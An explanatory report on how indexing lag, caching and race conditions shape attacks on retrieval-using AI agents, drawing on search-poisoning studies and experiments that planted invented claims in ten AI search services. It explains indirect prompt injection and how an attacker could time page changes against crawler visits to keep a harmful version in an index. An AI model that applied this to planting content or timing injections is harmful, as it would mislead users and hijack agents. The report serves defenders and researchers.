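# Timing, indexing lag and race conditions in attacks on AI agents that retrieve information

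## How a page reaches an agent, and where the delays arise

Many AI systems are now retrieval-using agents, meaning they fetch outside material while answering or acting. For example, an office assistant reads through a company's documents, and a browser agent opens a shop's page and places an order. The kind most people encounter is AI search, a service that searches the web and returns a written answer with cited sources.

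Much of that material comes from strangers, some of whom mean harm. An attacker can publish a false support number for a bank, or hide instructions in an ordinary-looking page so that a model may follow them as though its user had typed them. Security researchers call the second attack indirect prompt injection. Either attack can work only if the text reaches the model, which depends on timing. An agent usually works from copies of pages made at different times rather than from the live web, so a harmful page may reach no agents while it is online, or may continue to mislead them after its host has taken it down.

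### From publication to action

No central register of web pages exists, so a search engine first has to discover that a new page is there. According to Google's guide to how Search works, Google finds pages mainly by following links from pages it already knows or by reading a list of pages (a sitemap) that a site's owner submits. A page that is neither linked to nor listed in a sitemap may go undiscovered for a long time.

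Next, a program called a crawler visits the page and downloads it. Google's crawler uses an algorithm to decide which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to download from each. It slows down when a server returns errors, and it skips pages that the owner has closed to crawlers or that require a login. Every later step uses what the server sent on that visit, however long those steps take.

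Google then analyses the page's text and may store the result in its index, the searchable copy that the search system consults instead of the original pages. It groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so an edit to one of several near-identical pages may not show if another page represents them. The indexing lag is the time between a source being published, changed or deleted and the index reflecting it. For some pages this never happens, because Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or display any page.

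An indexed page still has to rank in search results. Google warns site owners that its tools may list a page as indexed even when it doesn't appear in results. Its ranking weighs hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so two people who ask the same question at the same time can get different pages.

After the search, the agent may work from the short extracts in the results or open some of the pages in full. It may get those pages live or from a cache, which stores earlier pages or answers for reuse. The page it opens may differ from what the search engine crawled, even if both fetch it in the same second. Google runs a page's scripts before indexing it, but Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* states that the tool Claude models use to open web pages does not support pages that scripts build as they load.

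Some of the text then drops out before the model reads it. Anthropic's tool cuts a page off at a length limit if the developer has set one, and in its newer version Claude can write code that filters the page first and keeps only the parts that look relevant. An agent can therefore fetch a page that contains a planted sentence without that sentence ever entering the model's input. Exposure means that the planted material reaches that input, so it is a stricter condition than retrieval. Citations are a poor guide to exposure because, according to OpenAI, a model often consults more addresses than it cites.

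Last, the agent acts: it writes the answer, clicks the button or sends the payment. The page may have changed again by then.

### Live page or stored copy

Whether an agent reads a live page or a stored one is partly a product setting. Developers who build on OpenAI's models get live access by default but can restrict searches to cached and indexed results. OpenAI says its newer interface for agents labels the options live, cached and disabled. Some organisations want stored pages for safety. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a version for businesses, schools and regulated bodies that answers only from the company's own index and cache, which reduces the chance of sending a user's query to an outside search provider. This gives less protection against harmful pages. OpenAI warns that stored content can still contain malicious instructions, and a harmful version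 of a page can stay in the cache after the owner has cleaned up the original.

Google's Gemini models mix the two. When a user supplies an address, the tool described in Google's *URL context* checks an internal index first and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy. A brand-new page may therefore arrive fresh, while a recently edited old page arrives stale, meaning that the copy no longer matches its source. Google Cloud's *URL context*, which documents the same order of steps for business customers, warns of this.

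An agent that "fetches" a page may receive a stored copy. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for a search tool on Amazon's cloud, uses "fetch" to mean retrieving a cached page from a snapshot of the web that Amazon keeps. The tool has the same setting for outside access as OpenAI's, with the same name and default, but AWS states that for now every request goes to the stored copy, even when the customer has permitted live access. Each of the tool's three American regions also runs its own search and fetch service and shares no index data with the others, so the same query could return different copies of a page in Virginia and Oregon.

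Anthropic's tool fetches pages from the web but caches them, and Anthropic cautions that the result may not be the latest version. *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool*, by a developer writing for the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a probable example. Claude kept giving the limits in Slack's official documentation as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, when the live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude cited the right address, and neither changing the model nor asking it to look again helped. The developer's best explanation was an old copy in the cache. This is one anecdote with an inferred cause, but it illustrates how stale content can appear to a user, as a wrong figure with a correct link.

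Anyone investigating an attack would want to know when the system copied the page. Anthropic's tool returns a retrieval time with each page, but OpenAI's offline search might not. OpenAI advises against using it when someone needs to prove what a page contained at a given time.

### What the operators state about delays

There are few published figures. The table gives those in the three companies' current documentation, including that for Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*. It also mentions robots.txt, the file where a site lists what crawlers may and may not visit.

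| Event | Stated time |
|---|---|
| Owner asks for a crawl of a new or changed page | Google: a few days to a few weeks |
| Owner asks to hide a page from results | Google: usually up to a day; the block lasts about six months |
| Owner deletes a page and makes no request | Google: it drops out after a recrawl; no figure |
| Site changes its robots.txt file | Google: up to 24 hours to reread the file, longer if the file is unreachable |
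| Site changes its robots.txt file | OpenAI: about 24 hours for ChatGPT search to adjust |
| Refresh of a given page in the offline index | OpenAI: no commitment |
| Life of a page in the fetch cache | Anthropic: no figure; the behaviour may change |

Site owners can do little to shorten the first of these delays. Repeating a request does not bring the crawler sooner, and Google does not accept payment for more frequent visits. Nobody can request a crawl of a site they do not manage, so a bank cannot request one for a stranger's fraudulent page that uses its name. Outsiders can report a result to Google as outdated, but Google refuses the request if the offending text is still on the page.

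The one-day removal is faster, but it only hides a page from Google's results. It does not affect the page itself, other search engines or Google's own crawling. If the same text appears at a second address, that address needs its own request. The page can return after about six months unless the owner has deleted it, put it behind a password or added a tag that forbids indexing. Owners who have cleaned a page can ask Google to wipe the old extract shown under the link, but the page may still come up in searches for the removed words until Google next indexes it. Google does not explain in either set of instructions whether hiding a page from search results also stops Gemini's address-reading tool from using the indexed copy.

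The 24 hours for robots.txt come from the internet standard for these files. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, tells crawlers not to rely on a saved copy of the file for longer than that unless the file is unreachable. According to John Mueller of Google, as reported by Search Engine Roundtable, results change only after Google has reread the file and then reprocessed each affected page individually, which may be quick or slow. The time in the table for Google is therefore only part of the delay, whereas OpenAI's figure is for its search results as a whole.

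Neither figure covers pages that ChatGPT opens because a user asked it to. OpenAI uses a separate program for those visits and says that robots.txt rules may not apply to it. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on December 9, 2025, the company removed wording that bound this program to the rules. A site can therefore disappear from ChatGPT's search answers within about a day and still be readable to any user who pastes its address into ChatGPT.

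### How long a harmful page stays visible

The attack window is the period in which an agent can be served the harmful version of a source. For a page that a crawler visits while it is online, simple arithmetic gives the length:

window = lifetime − lag in + lag out

"Lifetime" is the time from a page's publication to its deletion, "lag in" is the time from publication to its appearance in the index, and "lag out" is the time from deletion to its disappearance from the index. Suppose a page is online for 3 days, enters the index 2 days after publication, and drops out 6 days after deletion. The window runs from day 2 to day 9, which is 3 − 2 + 6 = 7 days, and for the last six of those days the page is no longer online.

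The formula applies only if the crawler visits before the page is deleted. If the crawler comes on day 4, it finds nothing, the page never enters the index, and the window is zero. If the crawler comes on day 1 but the index doesn't show the result until day 5, the window is 3 − 5 + 6 = 4 days, all of it after the deletion. An investigator who opened the address during those four days would find no page there.

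Lag out is the easiest term for defenders to shorten. If the page had been on a hacked site, and the site's owner had deleted it on day 3 and got it hidden within a day, the window would have been 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 days. This works only when the owner wants the page gone, so it does not help against attackers who publish on their own sites.

An agent that reads only live pages has no lag at either end, so its window is the page's lifetime plus however long any cache keeps a copy. A system that checks its index first and the live page second can be exposed for longer than one that uses either alone. If a user supplies the address of the page in the example, the system fetches the live page from the first hour, because the index has no copy yet. It then uses the indexed copy until day 9, so the window is nine days instead of seven.

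All these numbers are upper limits on exposure, because someone still has to ask a relevant question inside the window, and the page has to rank, be opened and remain after trimming. The lags are harder to know because the operators' ranges are so wide, but researchers have measured them from outside for ten AI search services.

### How often a stored copy is current

Many pages stay up and change, and for these the lag depends on how often the crawler returns. The standard model comes from the computer scientists Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina. Suppose that a page changes at random, on average λ times a day, and that a change is equally likely at any moment regardless of when the last one came. Suppose also that the crawler returns every I days and that its copy goes into use at once. Right after a visit the copy is current. The chance that it is still current t days later is the chance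 of no change in t days, which is e^(−λt). The average of that quantity over the interval from 0 to I is the fraction of time for which the copy matches its source:

F = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

With one change per 10 days (λ = 0.1) and a visit every 5 days, λI is 0.5 and F is (1 − 0.607) / 0.5, or about 79%. In roughly 61% of the five-day cycles, the page doesn't change and the copy stays correct. In the other 39%, the copy is wrong for an average of 2.7 days before the crawler returns. Daily visits would raise F to 95%, and visits every three weeks would lower it to 42%. F depends only on the product λI, so a page that changes every hour needs a visit every half hour to reach the same 79%.

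For security, the model's weak point is its assumption that pages change at random, without regard to the crawler's timetable. If a harmful version is live for one hour, at a random time, on a page crawled every 120 hours, the chance that a crawl catches it is 1 in 120. If one does, the index holds the harmful version for the next 120 hours. Random timing therefore makes exposure through the index rare but long, and the expected exposure is one hour, the same as on the live page.

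An attacker who can roughly predict the crawler's visits can time changes to a page so that the delay differs from that average. The harmful version might stay in the index for the full crawl interval while the live page looks harmless, or the index might hold a clean copy while the live page does the damage. F does not distinguish these cases from ordinary editing, because it gives a corrected comma and a swapped phone number the same weight. It is safer for a defender to plan for the worst case, which is a full crawl interval plus indexing time.

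Attackers who choose their moment were a problem for operating systems long before AI agents existed, and the flaw they exploit is called time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it had not changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger on races in file access. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case. On a Unix-style system, a privileged program receives the name of a file, checks that it may safely open the file, and then opens it by name. The system looks up the name again at each step, so an attacker who can alter the directory between the two steps can make the name point to a different file, such as one that only the privileged program may touch, and the program opens that file instead.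 Programmers fix the flaw by holding on to the file itself after the check, or by combining check and use into one operation that nothing can interrupt. What a web address points to can also change between lookups, and *Atomicity for Agents* applies the idea to browser agents, which may spend seconds planning a click on a page that is still changing.

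## Search-engine poisoning before and after AI answers: how long bad results lasted

Long before AI systems wrote the answers, fraudsters were getting false or harmful pages to rank for ordinary search queries, such as the name of a medicine or of a celebrity in the news. Researchers call this search-engine poisoning. The pages may be on the attacker's own site or on a hacked one, often a respectable site whose owner may not notice.

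Many poisoned results also involve cloaking, in which a site shows the search engine's crawler one page and the visitor another. The effect resembles that of a TOCTOU flaw, because the search engine checks a harmless page and the visitor receives a scam. But both versions exist at once, so nothing has to change between the check and the use, and crawling more often does not help. The danger lasts as long as the result keeps its ranking and the site keeps cloaking.

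### Cloaked results, followed for a week

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) measured both of those times. From March 1 to August 1, 2011, its system searched Google, Yahoo and Bing every four hours for trending terms and every day for 230 pharmacy terms. It opened each of the top 100 results twice, once as a visitor and once as a crawler, and compared the two pages. When it found cloaking, it repeated the search every four hours for a day and then daily to see whether the result was still there. It checked more than 47 million results in total.

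On Google, nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending terms left the top 100 within a day. Another 25% left over the next six days, so about 35% were still there after a week. Of all results for the same terms, cloaked or not, 20% left within a day and another 15% by the end of the week. If this ordinary turnover affects cloaked pages as much as others, it explains about half of their losses. Wang and colleagues could see only that a result had gone, so the cause of the other half is unclear. Google may have detected the cloaking, or the pages may have failed to hold ranks they had gained by manipulation.

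Cloaked results lasted longer on Yahoo than on Google, and on both engines those for pharmacy terms lasted longer than those for trending terms. Within two days, 45% of the cloaked results for trending terms and 30% of those for pharmacy terms had disappeared from Google. On Yahoo, the figures were 25% and 10%.

More than 80% of the cloaked pages were still cloaked seven days after the system first detected them. In most cases, then, the search engine rather than the site ended the exposure. Anyone who had saved the address, or who found it through another search engine, could still reach the scam.

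These lifetimes are for results anywhere in the top 100, and many of those results ranked low. For trending terms on Google, a cloaked result was 4.7 times as likely to be in positions 91 to 100 as in the top ten, so an agent that opens only the first few results would have encountered far fewer of them. Cloaked results for pharmacy terms were spread evenly over the ranking, so the agent would not have had this protection. The lifetimes can also understate the danger, because the system followed only the original pages, and a new cloaked page may have replaced one that dropped out.

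### Why breaking news is exposed

A trending term is one whose search volume has just jumped. When a story breaks, many people search for it before there are many reliable pages about it, so a bad page has little competition. Search engines and blacklists take time to detect the page, and by then most of the people who will search for the term may already have done so.

For *Fashion Crimes* (2011), Moore, Leontiadis and Christin searched Google and Yahoo between July 2010 and April 2011 for the terms on Google's hourly list of fast-rising searches, and kept searching for each term for up to three days after it left the list. For comparison, they also searched for 495 of the most popular terms of 2010. In the last three months of the study, they also checked the results against Safe Browsing, Google's blacklist of dangerous pages, and kept checking for two weeks after a term left the list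 of fast-rising searches. If a page was added to the blacklist only during that time, they counted it as malware that had initially gone undetected.

At an average moment, the trending searches returned 14.8 malware results that were already on the blacklist and 7.6 that were not, so the blacklist missed 34% of the malware results. For the steadily popular terms, the figures were 14.1 and 1.0, so it missed 7%. The steady terms led to many more visits to malware, an estimated 4.4 million a month against about 200,000 for trending terms. But the blacklist covered over 99% of those visits and only 76% of the trending ones, so trending terms led to more visits to unlisted malware, about 49,000 a month against 28,000. Moore and colleagues estimated these visits from search volumes and typical click rates and did not count actual victims.

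Malware appeared most often in the results for the least-searched trending terms. It affected 38% of terms that peaked below 1,000 searches a day, but only 6.2% of those that peaked above 100,000. A plausible reason is that a big story soon attracts enough legitimate pages to push the malicious ones down.

Wang and colleagues' finding that Google dropped cloaked results faster for trending terms than for pharmacy terms is still consistent with this, because removal speed has to be judged against how long people keep searching for a term. Removing a result within two days is too late for a story that people have forgotten by then, even though it would be quick for a drug that they look up all year.

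Moore and colleagues report the time between the first and last infection in groups of malicious sites that linked to one another. It was between 2 and 11 days in four small groups, more than eight months in two, and more than a year in the largest, which had 590 sites. These figures are the lengths of campaigns. The study did not measure how long individual results survived, and a campaign can last longer than any page in it.

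The data also cover one large attempt to fix the problem, Google's ranking change in late February 2011 to push down low-quality pages. Sites that consisted of little but advertising fell from 3.1% of Google's top-ten results for trending terms to 0.47% about a month later. Their share on Yahoo also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%, although Google's change did not apply there, so something else may have contributed. The data end in April 2011, too early to show whether the improvement lasted.

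### Hacked sites that stayed for months

The same ranking change had no lasting effect on another kind of abuse, in which hacked sites redirected searchers elsewhere, typically to an unlicensed pharmacy. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, tracked these sites in Google's results from April 2010 to September 2013, mainly for 218 queries about prescription drugs. After Google's change, the share of results that redirected fell by 2.3 percentage points, but by June 2011 it was 15.5 points higher than in April.

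Leontiadis and colleagues measured each infection from the first to the last day on which the site appeared in the search results and redirected visitors. They found 26,673 infections. A third lasted five days or less, and the median was 19 days. But 17% lasted at least six months, 8% lasted more than a year, and 459 sites stayed infected for two years or longer. When the study ended, 1,178 infections were still active, and the estimate allows for their unknown end dates. Counting only sites that appeared on at least two days, which removes many false alarms, raises the median to 34 days.

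An infection's life ended when either the site's owner cleaned it up or Google demoted it. The study does not separate the two, although only a clean-up removes the harm at its source.

These lifetimes are much longer than those Wang and colleagues found, partly because the two teams counted differently. Wang's team followed a single page in the results for particular terms. Leontiadis's team followed a whole site across all the drug queries, and counted it as alive throughout even if it vanished for a week and came back. Wang's 2011 figures are the better guide to how long one bad answer to one question lasts, while Leontiadis's 2014 figures better show how long a hacked site remains useful to an attacker.

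Over the years the clean-up got faster. The median life fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 by 2013, though it varied a lot from month to month. Yet the share of results that redirected visitors doubled, from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, before it fell somewhat. Simple arithmetic reconciles the two trends:

bad results in place = new bad results per day × average life in days

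A searcher's risk depends on how fast attackers add bad results multiplied by how long each one lasts, so shorter lifetimes do not by themselves make searching safer. If each result lasts half as long, attackers can keep the same number in place by adding new ones twice as fast. They added more than enough to make up for the shorter lifetimes, and the number of infected sites per 100 search results rose from about one in 2010 to nearly four in late 2012.

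Another 4.1% of the results were sites that began redirecting visitors only after they first appeared. Presumably the attackers had already hacked these sites but had not yet switched on the redirection. A system that checked each site only once, when it first ranked, would have passed them all.

### Old attacks on AI search

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested whether manipulated pages that ranked on Google also reached AI search. ("Black-hat SEO" means manipulating rankings against a search engine's rules.) They collected 1,000 pairs of a query and a manipulated page from Google's top 50 results for that query. They ran every query three times on nine AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the page. They calculated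 that 99.78% of the attacks failed.

That figure combines three filters. On average, the systems ran no search for 15.7% of the queries. When they searched, they failed to retrieve the bad page 98.2% of the time. When they retrieved it, they left it out of the answer 85.2% of the time. The share that got past all three filters is 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148, or about 0.22%.

Much of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT cited none of the bad pages, but it ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. In about 69% of those cases, or more than half of all the tests, it didn't search because it mistook the query for a statement. Many of the systems also reword a query before they search. When Chen and colleagues gave the reworded queries to Google itself, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the bad page, so the rewording kept it out without any judgment of the page.

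The choice of pages also helped. Each page was chosen because it had ranked on Google for one exact query, and a different search engine would probably have dropped many of them with or without AI. Others may have disappeared before the test. If their median lives were 19 to 34 days, as in the 2014 study, even a few weeks between collection and testing would have reduced their number.

The 0.22% figure also understates exposure for an agent that might obey hidden instructions. Such an agent can be exposed to a page without citing it, so only the first two filters protect it. Together they let through about 1.5% (0.843 × 0.018), seven times as much. This figure is rough because Chen and colleagues could not see which pages ChatGPT and Gemini had retrieved.

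The average hides differences between systems, as five of the nine cited none of the pages. Multiplying the published rates gives about 0.6% for Perplexity and 1.6% for Komo, a much smaller service. The tests used models such as gpt-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old. Chen and colleagues also warn that pages designed for AI search do better than older spam pages. The result is good evidence that these systems resisted older spam, but weak evidence about how they handle attackers who have adapted.

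It is weaker still for breaking news. The trending terms in the test came from the six months ending in April 2025, so most had probably stopped trending before anyone entered them into an AI system. In another experiment, with 56 planted pages, the pages about breaking news succeeded more often than the others.

AI search may make hacked sites more useful to attackers. Most of the systems favoured well-known domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference keeps out a lot of junk, but it would not keep out a hacked university site, the kind of site drug sellers used in 2010.

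Chen and colleagues measured whether a bad page appeared in the answers, not how long it kept appearing, so their study has no equivalent of the one-day losses of 2011 or the 19-day median of 2014. Those older lifetimes do not carry over directly to AI services, which may rank pages differently from Google and may read stored copies that refresh on a separate schedule.

### False support numbers in AI answers

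In 2026, reports described a campaign known as Dark Sourcery, which planted false customer-support contacts for AI search to pick up. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (September 28, 2026), which probably concerns the same campaign, describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search directing people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reported that fake call-centre numbers on Google were costing travellers thousands of dollars. Nothing shows that the same people were behind both.

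A false phone number needs no cloaking because the AI answer itself delivers it to the user. Someone who dials the number without opening the source page gets no protection from the browser's blacklist, which covered most of the malware visits in 2011. Taking the page down helps only once the AI service stops repeating the number.

News reports like these show that false numbers reach users, but they do not measure how long any one number stays in the answers. To measure that, someone would have to ask the same questions every few hours from the first sighting until the number disappeared, similar to the work Wang and colleagues did for cloaked pages.

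## Ten AI search services: how soon new posts were cited and how long deleted ones lingered

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, comes close to that design. The team posted harmless invented claims on public websites, asked ten AI search services about them every day, then deleted the posts and kept asking. Because the team wrote the posts, it knew when each one went up and came down, which outsiders rarely know about a scammer's page.

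ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity mainly serve the English-language web. The other six services are Chinese: Doubao (ByteDance), Wenxin (Baidu), Yuanbao (Tencent), Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Planted claims and two ways of counting them

In March 2026 the team asked every service 120 ordinary questions to see which websites each one cited. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin. Many of these sites accept posts from anyone who registers. In April the team chose nine such sites and posted three articles on each: one about an invented engineering concept, one about an invented keyboard, and one about the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

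Every article contained markers, made-up phrases or numbers that let the team trace a later answer to the page. Most were names of nonexistent institutes, false report numbers and oddly exact percentages. Before posting, the team asked all ten services about the invented topics and checked that fewer than 5% of them gave a specific answer. With only ten services, this meant that none could. The services already had information about the programming debate, so for that topic the team checked only that the markers were new.

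After posting, the team asked each service five questions per topic at about the same time every day, with memory features switched off where possible. Seven days of this should give 10 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 1,050 answers, and the team collected 1,004. It calculated two rates:

cite rate = answers that cite at least one of the test pages / all answers

marker appearance rate = answers that contain at least one marker / all answers

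Over the whole week, the cite rate was 17.5% (176 answers) and the marker appearance rate was 7.5% (75 answers). An answer can cite a page without using anything distinctive from it, or repeat a marker without linking to any of the pages. A marker is better evidence of exposure than a citation because the model could only have got it from the pages.

The published marker count for the week is 75, but the counts for answers given after a service had first cited an article on the topic add up to only 73. If both figures are right, two answers repeated a planted claim before the service had cited any article on that topic. Someone who monitored only the citations would have missed them.

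### Time to first citation

Eight of the ten services cited the invented concept within seven days. The first citations came from 24 hours to more than five days after posting.

The sample sizes show roughly when each service made its first citation. Liu and colleagues report each service's results from that day on, with up to five answers per day. A sample of 35 therefore covers all seven days, and a sample of 20 covers the last four. Grok and Google AI have slightly fewer than 35 answers but more than 30, the maximum for a Day 2 start, so they must have started on Day 1. The table gives these inferred start days and the two rates from each start day to the end of the week.

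| Service | First cited the concept | Answers from then on | Cite rate | Marker appearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Day 1 | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | Day 1 | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Google AI | Day 1 | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | Day 1 | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| Wenxin | Day 3 | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Kimi | Day 4 | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | Day 4 | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | Day 7 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
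| Qwen | Not in the first week | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Not in the first week | – | – | – |

Yuanbao's 100% rests on five answers from a single day, and the team's 95% confidence interval for it runs from 57% to 100%.

No service had the same delay for every topic. Qwen cited articles on two topics on Day 1 but never cited any on the third, an invented concept, even though the team kept asking about it for 15 days. Wenxin cited articles on the concept on Day 3 and on the other two topics on Day 5. DeepSeek cited none of the articles that week. It had given sources for 87% of the ordinary questions in March, so the cause probably wasn't a general failure to search.

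Time to first citation is at least as long as the indexing lag, because a service may index a page days before the page ranks well enough to appear in an answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which collected daily answers from AI search services for 90 days, found that the services rewrite a question into new search queries each time they answer it. The same question can therefore return a page one day but not the next.

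With only five questions a day, some chance misses will look like delay. After ChatGPT first cited the concept, it did so in 35% of its answers. If each answer is independent, the chance that all five in a day omit the concept is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so the Day 4 figure is unlikely to be more than a day late. Wenxin cited the keyboard articles in only 13% of its answers, so its chance of a day without any citation is about 49%. With more questions, its first citation could easily have appeared on Day 3 or 4 instead of Day 5.

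Google AI's first-day citation is compatible with the days or weeks that Google quotes for a requested crawl. That range covers every site on the web, and the test articles were on large sites that AI services already cited heavily.

Another experiment shows that the choice of site affects how soon a post is cited. The team wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations and posted one of each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the often-cited site produced the first citation or marker. In one pair, the other site was the team's own, and no service cited it within a week, even after the team increased the number of posts there to 40. Those posts might still have been cited later. Someone trying to contain a false claim may have less than a day to react if it appears on an often-cited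 site and more than a week if it appears on a rarely cited one.

The shortest delay followed a paid promotion. The team paid a company that sells visibility in AI answers $14 to promote an invented research technique. The payment went through at 18:16, and by 18:44 the seller had put 13 posts online. Doubao cited one of them at 19:44, about an hour after the posting was complete and at most an hour and a half after the payment. Its answer also repeated the post's markers, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

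This result covers one purchase, one topic and one service, so it shows that such speed is possible, but not how common it is. It doesn't conflict with the first experiment, in which daily questions could not distinguish a delay of one hour from one of twenty. The seller controlled the accounts, so the team could not take down the pages left by the purchase and could only ask the seller and the websites to delete them.

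### Why 17.5% and 62.9% measure different things

Liu and colleagues report that 17.5% of all answers in the first week cited the articles. They also report a cite rate of 62.9% for the invented concept after a service had first cited it. The second figure is more than three times the first, but it differs in both topic and starting point. The published counts make it possible to change one at a time:

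| | Every answer in the week | Only answers from a service's first citation onwards |
|---|---|---|
| All three topics | 17.5% (176 of 1,004) | 46.9% (176 of 375) |
| Invented concept only | about 37–42% (129 of 304 to 350) | 62.9% (129 of 205) |

The range in the lower-left cell comes from the study's design. There were at most 350 answers on each topic, so at least 304 of the 1,004 must have been about the concept. All 129 answers that cited the concept also belong in that cell, because none can come before the first citation.

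Both changes raise the rate a great deal. Counting only from the first citation removes 629 answers, none of which cited the articles. Some came from the days before a service found the articles, and the rest came from services that never cited the topic. Counting this way also guarantees that each remaining group contains at least one success, which matters most in a group as small as Yuanbao's.

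The left-hand column gives the risk for a person who asks about a newly posted claim at a random time that week and can't know whether the service has found it yet. The right-hand column shows how consistently a service keeps citing a page once it has found it, which is more useful to someone who has just seen a false claim in an answer and wants to know whether other users are seeing it too.

The team's confidence interval for the 17.5% figure, 15.3% to 20.0%, is probably too narrow. The formula treats the 1,004 answers as independent, but they came from repeatedly asking ten services about the same three topics. Choosing three other topics could change the result by much more than two or three percentage points.

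### Crowded topics, and ten more invented ones

The concept was by far the easiest of the three topics to get cited. Only three services cited the articles on the programming debate in the first week. After the first citation, 18.8% of their answers cited the articles and 3.5% contained a marker. Liu and colleagues suggest that their articles had less effect because many pages on the subject already existed.

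That can't be the whole explanation, because the keyboard was as fictitious as the concept and also reached only three services. Its cite rate after the first citation was 36%, and its marker appearance rate was 4.7%. The questions may account for part of the gap. Those about the concept began by asking what it was, which only the test pages could answer, while those about the keyboard began with a buyer's needs, which many real keyboards could meet. The team acknowledges that topic, competition and question purpose all varied together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

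To check whether the result for the first concept would repeat, the team invented ten more topics, including a toy, a bookstore, a theme park and a television show. It published three posts about each online and asked every service three questions about each topic daily for a week. Nine of the ten topics appeared in answers. Four were first cited on Day 1 and five on Day 2.

Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the posts and 28.8% contained a marker. The citation rate covers the whole week, so it is comparable to the 17.5%, not the 62.9%. It is higher than the 17.5% partly because all ten topics were invented and the team used the three websites that had worked best in the first experiment. The test therefore shows that the effect extends to other invented topics, but not that a typical post on a typical site would do as well.

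The cite rate ranged from 0% for a scented storage box to 58% for a photography project. The box seems to have failed because the services misread its name or rewrote it before searching. Similar errors kept most of the spam out in Chen and colleagues' test. DeepSeek again cited nothing. Yuanbao, which had not cited the original concept until Day 7, was among the three services that cited the most topics this time, so one slow result is weak evidence of how a service will treat the next page.

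Some of the same researchers had worked on that earlier test, in which almost no manipulated pages reached an AI answer. The results are compatible because the earlier test used existing spam, whereas this one used new articles on sites that the services already favoured, mostly about things nobody else had written about. An attacker who invents a product can easily get it into AI answers, but then has to find people who will ask about it. Popular questions already have an audience, but an attacker who tries to change the answers to them faces far more competition.

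### After the pages came down

The team kept asking about the original 27 articles for 15 days. It deleted all of them after the questions on Day 11, so the answers on Days 12 to 15 show how the services handled deleted pages.

By Day 10, Doubao was citing the articles on the invented concept 34 times a day, or nearly seven times in each of its five daily answers. Citations fell after the deletion, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles on all four remaining days, and several other services did so occasionally. Citations of the articles on the programming debate had stopped by Day 12.

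Citations of the keyboard articles came mainly from Qwen before the deletion, and from Yuanbao and Doubao afterwards. Yuanbao had not cited them at all in the first week. It may have crawled them before the deletion and been slow to use its copies, though the study can't confirm this.

For Doubao and the concept, the window formula gives a lower limit of 11 − 1 + 4 = 14 days, because the articles were online for about 11 days, the lag in was at most a day, and the lag out was at least four days. The measurements give no upper limit, because Doubao was still citing the articles at the last one. The team says it checked the services again after its clean-up, but it published no later dates.

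Liu and colleagues suggest that cached pages, slow index updates or other stale stored material were the cause. This is an inference, since nobody outside the companies could see what the services had retrieved. Some websites may also have kept copies that the team could not remove, a possibility its clean-up plan allowed for. A service that read such a copy would not have been out of date.

Two other studies make stale copies a plausible explanation, though neither examined Doubao. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested four services on 90 public pages and used control questions to measure how often answers were wrong for reasons other than staleness. Anthropic's service gave stale answers for 20 pages, compared with three misses on the control questions. For the other three services, stale answers did not clearly outnumber control misses, so the results were inconclusive.

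*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.1% of the addresses cited by OpenAI's deep research agent did not open, and that about two-thirds of those had once been real pages. Every dead address given by four other OpenAI models that search the web was invented. A dead link in an ordinary answer could therefore be either a page that once existed or an invented address. The Fudan team avoided this problem because it knew which addresses had existed.

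The Fudan team took down every article at once, so we don't know how much of the fall in citations deletion caused. Search results come and go anyway, as Wang and colleagues saw on Google in 2011. If the team had left half of its articles online, it could have separated the effect of deletion from this ordinary turnover. Some deleted articles certainly lingered, because their addresses were still in the answers.

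### A hoax that became news

Two months before the Fudan team posted its articles, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported a much simpler test to a far larger audience in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026). He spent 20 minutes on an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results repeated the ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

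His article, on a personal website, appeared within a day, while the Fudan team's 40 self-hosted posts went uncited for a week. Crawlers may have covered one site better than the other. The topics also differed, since real pages already existed about the travel destinations but no other page ranked journalists as hot-dog eaters.

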